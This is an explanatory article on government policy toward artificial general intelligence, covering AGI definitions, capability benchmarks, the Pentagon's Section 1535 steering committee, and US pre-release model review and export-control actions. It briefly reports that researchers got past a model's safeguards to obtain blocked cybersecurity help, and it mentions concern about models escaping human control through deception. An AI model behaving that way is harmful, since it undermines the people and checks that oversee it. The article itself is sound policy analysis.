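# Public policy for artificial general intelligence: why there is so little and what exists

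## What AGI policy means, and the claim that there is none

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Several large companies are openly trying to build one or the other. AGI policy consists of the laws, public bodies, plans and international agreements that governments use to deal with AGI itself as well as the AI products already on sale.

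Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), three researchers at the Australian National University, found almost no such policy when they surveyed research on how to keep AGI safe. In its last section before the conclusions, which is about governments, *AGI Safety Literature Review* states, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist."

The claim that there was no AGI policy is narrower than it sounds. Governments were already working on AI in 2018, but Everitt and colleagues thought nobody could separate a policy on AGI from the default policy on AI as a whole. That default policy consisted of funding, through grants, joint funding with industry and tax concessions, and a first look at ethical, legal and social issues, with detailed proposals to come later. National AI strategies usually contained no AGI policy.

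The European Union had the most policy on paper. Its 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, set new transparency rules for algorithmic decisions about people. EU bodies and their industry partners had committed more than 3 billion euros to research on AI and robotics, and had held two rounds of public consultation on a civil liability framework proposed by the European Parliament. The EU still had no overarching policy framework, and the European Commission had promised a first draft for April 2018 at the earliest.

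Elsewhere, governments mostly put investment first. South Korea and Japan started large investment programmes after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a human champion at Go, and after China announced its own ambitions. Japan also allowed experimental rules in some sectors. Britain had begun work on a preliminary framework for robotics and AI and had set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. China's July 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. In the US, the Obama administration had begun to consult on a federal framework for AI investment and development, but the first Trump administration dropped the effort and concentrated instead on military AI and cybersecurity.

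Everitt and colleagues' quick survey covers six jurisdictions in about three pages and relies partly on news stories and a consultancy's report. They describe no systematic search of statutes or agency mandates, so they infer the absence of AGI policy from what governments were visibly doing. The inference is reasonable, since nothing they list concerns AGI. Not everyone they surveyed thought more regulation would help. Some wanted a global regulator, but the risk researcher Seth Baum feared that rules imposed from outside would lead AI researchers to look for ways around them. He preferred measures that would make researchers want to build safe systems.

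Three years later Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, pointed to the same gap in how governments treated companies. By 2021 several firms were saying publicly that they meant to build AGI. Gooen argued that if a company announced it was assembling a private nuclear arsenal, the government would take an interest at once. A firm with a commanding lead in AGI might gain power on a similar scale, yet governments treated these firms' announcements like those of any other exciting technology company. Gooen, who disclaimed expertise in government, suspected that officials took the talk for marketing. Governments have since passed laws and founded institutes that might answer the complaint, depending on how one defines AGI.

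### Competing definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. People now use it for almost any very capable AI, and it has no agreed legal definition.

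OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This avoids the question of what intelligence is, but leaves open which work counts, such as whether plumbing does. A government that waited for proof of AGI would probably get it from the labour market, after AGI had already arrived.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) has no single threshold for AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper comparing ways to settle claims about AGI, the scheme grades performance, meaning how well a system does a task, separately from generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. Performance rises from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, measured against human percentiles. Autonomy is a third scale and does not affect the level. The paper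 also finds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. A statute that adopted the scheme in full would therefore let a regulated company change what the statute covers.

Policy researchers tend to prefer a plainer definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, uses the term mainly for human-level general capability. This is close to an older survey definition, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The review sets aside the broader idea of "transformative" AI, which is defined by how much a system changes the world. Defining AGI by capability helps governments because, at least in principle, tests can detect a capability before it affects the economy.

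Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition. DeepMind's researchers had already placed the ChatGPT of 2023 in their lowest general class, "emerging AGI", so GPT-5 belongs at least there, and AGI of a modest kind has existed for years. GPT-5 falls well short of OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) comes out somewhere in between. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten domains drawn from the psychology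 of intelligence testing, and scores GPT-5 at 57% and the earlier GPT-4 at 27%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A law that took effect "when AGI exists" would have been in force since 2023 if "emerging AGI" counted, but would not yet be in force under the other two definitions.

Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed a more careful test. They list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. A tester would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate what share of the adults the system beats on each faculty. A system that fell below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps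 in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so a regulator could not yet run the full test.

### AGI policy and general AI policy

Because the definition of AGI is so unsettled, searching for the term alone is a poor way to find AGI policy. A public measure can qualify by naming AGI or superintelligence, by applying to systems because their capabilities come close to either, or by planning for their effects, such as a sudden loss of jobs. General AI policy covers everything else governments do about AI, such as research grants, privacy rules, bans on discriminatory hiring software, and liability for faulty products.

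One way to tell AGI policy from other AI policy is to ask whether a measure would lose its point if everyone in government became certain that AGI was impossible. Privacy rules on automated decisions would continue unchanged, since they apply to a simple credit-scoring formula as much as to the most advanced model. A duty to test models for the ability to escape human control would lose most of its purpose. The answer is less clear for a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and a legislature may have chosen the number with AGI in mind or simply to spare small firms the paperwork. Legal terms can also mislead, as with the EU's "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can perform many different tasks, not AGI.

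Whether AGI needs its own category of policy is open to question. Liability and criminal law bind the makers of a very capable system as they bind anyone else, and a legislature that regulates AI well may not need a separate statute for AGI. The argument for a separate category is that ordinary AI law mostly deals with a particular use and a particular harm, often after the harm has happened, while the dangers that worried Everitt and colleagues and Gooen arise earlier and do not depend on any one use. Developers might lose control of a system, or one company might gain power that no state could check. Someone who takes these dangers seriously will want rules that apply before release, perhaps before training, but someone who thinks them remote will find general AI policy sufficient.

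### What AI can do in December 2026

The case for calling AGI remote has weakened. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and Claude has since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025, with a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finish 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models do less well on open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new AI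 evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, though according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the newest models have moved from clearly below the bar to borderline. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

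METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model has an estimated one-in-two chance of success. To measure it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a typical completion time for each. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore based on how long tasks take people, and the model may need far less time. The human testers also arrive without background knowledge of the project, like a new hire, so METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a full day of an experienced professional's work.

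There is real dispute about how far the figure applies to ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, those tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for badly posed requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict tasks more than thirty times longer. Much of the gap comes from how messy real work is, and the stricter success rate explains part of the difference from METR's headline number. Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trend. They are weaker evidence that AI is far from affecting its own development, because thousands of short tasks can still speed up a laboratory. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded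 that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary.

In 2018, Everitt and colleagues defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks", in contrast to the narrow programs of the time. Today's models arguably meet that definition. They do not yet meet OpenAI's, and they would fail the ten-faculty test if the memory gaps found in GPT-5 persist. Governments can no longer justify having no AGI policy by saying that nothing like AGI is in sight.

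### Four questions to ask of a policy

A document with AGI in its title may still change nothing, so it is worth asking four questions about any measure a government has adopted or someone has proposed.

A measure that neither names AGI nor specifies a capability near it probably belongs to general AI policy, even if it is useful.

AI policies differ in whom they oblige to do what. China's 2017 aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 places no duty on companies. A minister's duty to write a report is also much lighter than a developer's duty to submit a model for pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines the model before the public can use it.

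Which body is responsible, and what staff, money and legal access to the models does it have? METR's researchers had access at Anthropic because the company allowed it, and Mother Jones notes that such access remains at companies' discretion.

What happens if nobody complies? The answer may be a fine or a blocked release, and quite often it is nothing at all.

The privacy law that Everitt and colleagues cited is a useful test case. Its Article 22 doesn't mention AGI or specify any capability. It places obligations on organisations that make significant decisions about people by purely automated means, and gives those people rights against them. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Article 22 would therefore protect someone whose loan application an AGI had turned down, but it doesn't govern whether a company may build the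 AGI.

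## The Pentagon committee that US law requires to plan for AGI

The United States has a law that names AGI. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI. Congress treats this yearly defence policy bill as one that has to pass, so members add measures that might never get a vote on their own. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through these defence bills. The 2026 act is 1,259 pages long. The Senate passed it by 77 votes to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

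### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

The committee originated in *S. 2604* (2025), a short bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December, when House and Senate negotiators published their compromise text, the name had become the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported. The enacted text, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces in full, kept the bill's members, co-chairs, report date and end date but changed much of the rest.

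Rounds's bill defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for particular jobs. That is close to the ordinary research meaning, though the word "potential" is so vague that people could dispute whether almost any strong model qualifies. An earlier version of the defence bill used the same definition, Kraus notes, but the final act does not define AGI. It does define "artificial intelligence", by reference to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and "innovation ecosystem", meaning a regional network of companies, universities and public institutions. The committee can therefore decide for itself what counts as AGI. The lack of a definition does little harm in a planning exercise, because nobody's rights or duties depend on it, but it would make a law that banned or licensed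 AGI unworkable.

The other change is that the act focuses less on AGI. All five duties in Rounds's bill were about AGI. Four of the six duties in the act mention AGI, mostly as one item within "advanced artificial intelligence". The other two cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, a phrase that fits the chatbots Pentagon staff already use. If officials ruled AGI out, the committee in the act would still have most of its work, while Rounds's committee would have had none.

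Congress also made parts of Rounds's bill stricter. The bill asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" without giving their purpose. The act asks for ethical, policy and technical guardrails to prevent misuse and to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". It also requires the committee to meet at least once every three months, while Rounds's bill had no rule on meetings. Congress dropped passages on paying for AGI through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees, and on partnerships with private companies.

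### Members and duties

Section 1535 gives seats to thirteen officials. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, co-chair the committee. The other members are the seconds-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the four under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's central AI office. The Secretary may add people from the military departments, innovation centres and elsewhere in the Pentagon, but no other federal department has a seat.

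Most of the committee's duties concern the Pentagon's own preparations. It must write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist now, and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, including frontier models (the most capable of their time), AI agents, new chip designs, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The committee must assess how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders, and write an adoption strategy that covers funding, staff, infrastructure, measurable goals, and whether people could override the AI.

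The committee's remaining two duties are to assess where adversaries' military use of AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and to prepare ways to defend against it.

The word "existing" in the committee's first duty is ambiguous. It could refer to December 2025, when Trump signed the act, or to the day the committee meets. The best public models of December 2026 are already more advanced than any that existed at the signing, so on the first reading the committee's subject includes models already on sale. On the second reading, the subject shifts to more advanced systems with every release.

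By 31 January 2027, the Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to the defence committees of Congress. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee's powers and duties end on 31 December 2027.

All of these obligations fall on Pentagon officials. Section 1535 does not require AI companies to hand over models, answer questions or tell the committee what they are building. It also sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so only members of Congress who notice the delay can enforce it.

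### Why the committee might achieve little, and why it might still help

The fullest analysis of the provision comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that although the committee's mandate is broad, Congress's only procedural requirements were regular meetings and one report. Depending on when the committee first met, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

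It also has no staff or budget of its own, so it must rely on what the Pentagon already has, which may leave it short of staff. Congressional auditors found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

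Basumallik and colleagues expect the members, who run large organisations, to be tempted to send subordinates in their place. A junior officer can draft a report that satisfies Congress but cannot easily settle a dispute between the Army and the under secretary for research over who may switch on an autonomous system, so the hard questions would be put off. They add that such committees sometimes do more to signal concern than to get anything done.

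Basumallik and colleagues still think the committee could be useful. Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for the attention of the department's leaders, and a legal duty to report to Congress gives AGI a claim on that attention that it would otherwise lack. The Pentagon has used similar committees to push through changes in software and autonomous weapons. The committee will also exist for eleven months after its report, and it could spend that time putting its findings into practice. The act requires no specific product in those months, so they say Congress would probably have to keep the work going with letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

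Much then depends on whether the people in charge want the committee to matter, and the signs are poor. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI do what people intend. It also creates a board to remove obstacles to faster adoption. Kraus warns about another safety provision in the same act, a framework for assessing the department's current AI models, which officials may apply less cautiously than its wording suggests. Section 1535 is more exposed to that risk because it leaves the choice of policy entirely to the department. Its sponsors in Congress may not mind, since the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the AGI policy under accelerating AI adoption.

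### Whether the committee has met

The act required the Secretary to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee. In the letter, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days and proposed six subjects for the committee, nearly all about China. Banks wanted to know how well the US can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, and how Chinese leaders think about AGI. He asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the US could detect a secret Chinese data centre from its power use, cooling or chip purchases. He also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly,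 and whether that could give one country a lasting lead.

These questions are serious and more specific than anything in the act. They would also pull the committee towards its two duties on adversaries and away from what the Pentagon itself should do with such a system. In June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported another letter from Banks, which urged the administration to consider self-improving AI in any voluntary federal testing of new models.

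As of early December, there appears to be no public evidence that the committee has met. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, holds one of the thirteen seats and gave written evidence to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes targeting software, drones, data centres and a chatbot platform with 1.2 million users, but mentions neither the committee nor AGI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June that the Secretary had established or convened the committee. They mention Banks's request for a briefing but no reply.

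This is weak evidence that the committee does not exist. The act does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, and senior officers discuss many things in private. Stanley's statement was about one office's programmes, and Stanley is not a co-chair. But the silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee is working or neglected. Congress could have avoided this. Section 1533 of the same act, which creates the team that will assess current AI models, requires the department to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, starting with the team's creation. Basumallik and colleagues think a similar rule might have helped here.

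Changes at the Pentagon have since made its AI work harder to follow. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", and in November Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, and the Pentagon said the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A federal document from late 2026 that uses "Super Intelligence" may therefore not be about superintelligence. Experts have urged the renamed office to tell the public more, as its predecessor did, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

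ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump formed to coordinate federal work on AI under the Director of National Intelligence. One of its members is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who also has a seat on the Section 1535 committee by law. The force's work extends beyond the Pentagon, unlike the committee's, and the president is interested in it. It could easily draw attention away from the committee, which has no staff.

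### Attempts to go further in the next defence bill

Some members of Congress wanted the defence bill for fiscal 2027 to do more about AGI. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals for the Senate's version as of March. One would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, and another would add threats from AGI to the AI chief's responsibilities.

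In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much larger effort, a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including biological and nuclear applications, cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. The initiative's staff would sort AGI into tiers, run war games, and plan how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and data centre operators in an emergency. They would also assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure central project.

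The amendment seems designed to fix weaknesses in Section 1535. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The AI chief would have to tell Congress every year how many posts were filled, set measurable benchmarks for each duty, and explain any benchmarks the office missed. The amendment still specified no amount of funding. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention it in their July account of the House and Senate drafts, which focuses on autonomous weapons, procurement and the reporting of AI incidents.

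Congress had not finished the 2027 bill by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Disputes over the budget and over military action against Iran made the timing uncertain. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. The Pentagon committee's report is due within weeks of their taking over.

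## How the US government tests and restricts frontier models

Section 1535 binds only Pentagon officials. Other federal agencies deal with the AI companies directly, mostly by agreement. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any AI licensing, which would require official permission to build or release a model.

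### Federal policy before June 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations of computation to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to cover the training itself, the developer's protections against theft, and the results of safety tests, but companies did not need permission to proceed. The order was aimed at models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might escape human control through deception. It did not name AGI, but its concern about human control came close to the subject.

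*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the 2023 order, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The first part opens with the statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The plan places no duties on developers and does not use the term AGI. It comes closest to addressing AGI when it calls for research on how to understand and control advanced models, and for government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

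The plan gave the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models by agreement with their makers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other frontier companies. Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed to testing in May 2026, but the details later disappeared from the department's website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

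CAISI cannot stop a release, whatever its tests find. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

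### How Executive Order 14409 works

Concern about AI-enabled hacking prompted the 2026 executive order. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and limited its release. Officials were already considering pre-release reviews of models, and an early unsigned draft of the order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

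By May the draft order made review voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the event that day. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS News. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

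Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a review process with AI developers. Developers enter the process voluntarily, by asking the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".

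The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order directs the agencies to build a classified set of tests and choose the score at which a model is covered, but does not define a covered model itself. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no right to know the threshold in advance.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it under rules that protect the company's secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get the model before the public does. News accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer because the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model first.

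The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant for defense, so that a hospital system or a bank, for example, could find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals got the same tool. But the choice also determines which firms get a new model first, and the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

The order does not specify what happens if the government's testers find something alarming. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release and no procedure for delaying a release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can stay out of the process without breaking any rule in the order.

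The threshold depends entirely on "advanced cyber capabilities", so it could cover a narrow program that only breaks into computers, but not a model that could do most office work or design its own successor if that model were poor at hacking. The order would make sense even if AGI were impossible, because a tool that finds thousands of software flaws is dangerous anyway. It is therefore only indirectly AGI policy. The threshold would probably catch a system close to AGI, but only because the models that are best at hacking today are general models that also write excellent software.

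The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against outside attack. A memorandum that Trump signed three days after his own order does require AI systems in the national security agencies to be controllable, but it doesn't cover what companies build or sell.

The order provides no new money and relies on existing budgets. Its other new project is a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 to fund the clearinghouse. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE but did not name any company that had joined.

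### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5, which was on sale to the public, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

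According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had meant to block. This raised fears that attackers would do the same. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and that such work was routine for people who defend networks. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify any specific threat.

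Executive Order 14409 gives the administration no power to compel anyone, so it used export controls instead. The bureau normally restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, but under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A legal essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained fit. A model's future answers do not exist yet, and the bureau's own position is that potential access alone does not count as a release. The government might instead have put the models on its control list, but the category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was to come from a Biden rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

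Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Anthropic had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the next day, suggested that the shutdown continued that dispute. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Both accounts could be true, and the government has not published the evidence that would help to assess them.

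The government first let a limited set of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately, so other companies have no published rule to follow if they want to avoid the same treatment.

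### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but thought complying was the best way to reach wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead.

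Until the GPT-5.6 episode, it was possible to think the government was singling out Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that the episode showed the government was setting a policy for the industry.

The episode is also hard to reconcile with what David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, wrote when the order came out. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks expected it to apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" like Mythos, and not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". GPT-5.6 was an incremental version, at least by its number. It may still have been a large step in hacking ability, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the threshold.

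### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, an official confirmed on 3 August. The official said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An official told Axios that the document was unclassified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

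The framework was still secret five weeks later. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government did not have to publish test results or name the companies that took part. Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", so at least one large developer was taking part.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the procedure, the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified tests or the threshold. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside the programme cannot know why they were left out. It also argues that the request is urgent because every new model passes through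 the process, so a text released after a long lawsuit would describe decisions already made.

In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Officials withheld one of them, a seven-page document dated 31 July and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", under three exemptions: for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The document may contain some classified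 passages, or the official may have been wrong.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* in September that the big companies had read the framework's rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. Politico had reported earlier that the framework covers only top-tier products from American developers.

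Much of this could be public without helping an attacker. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy compares AI with encryption software. For decades the government kept its assessment methods secret but published the key lengths above which a product needed export review, so companies knew whether the rules applied to them. De Mooy proposes a similar system for AI, with a public threshold for computation or capability as a first screen, followed by classified tests. She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle.

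### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The government's latest dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI concern discoveries the companies made with models they had not released. On 5 December, they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

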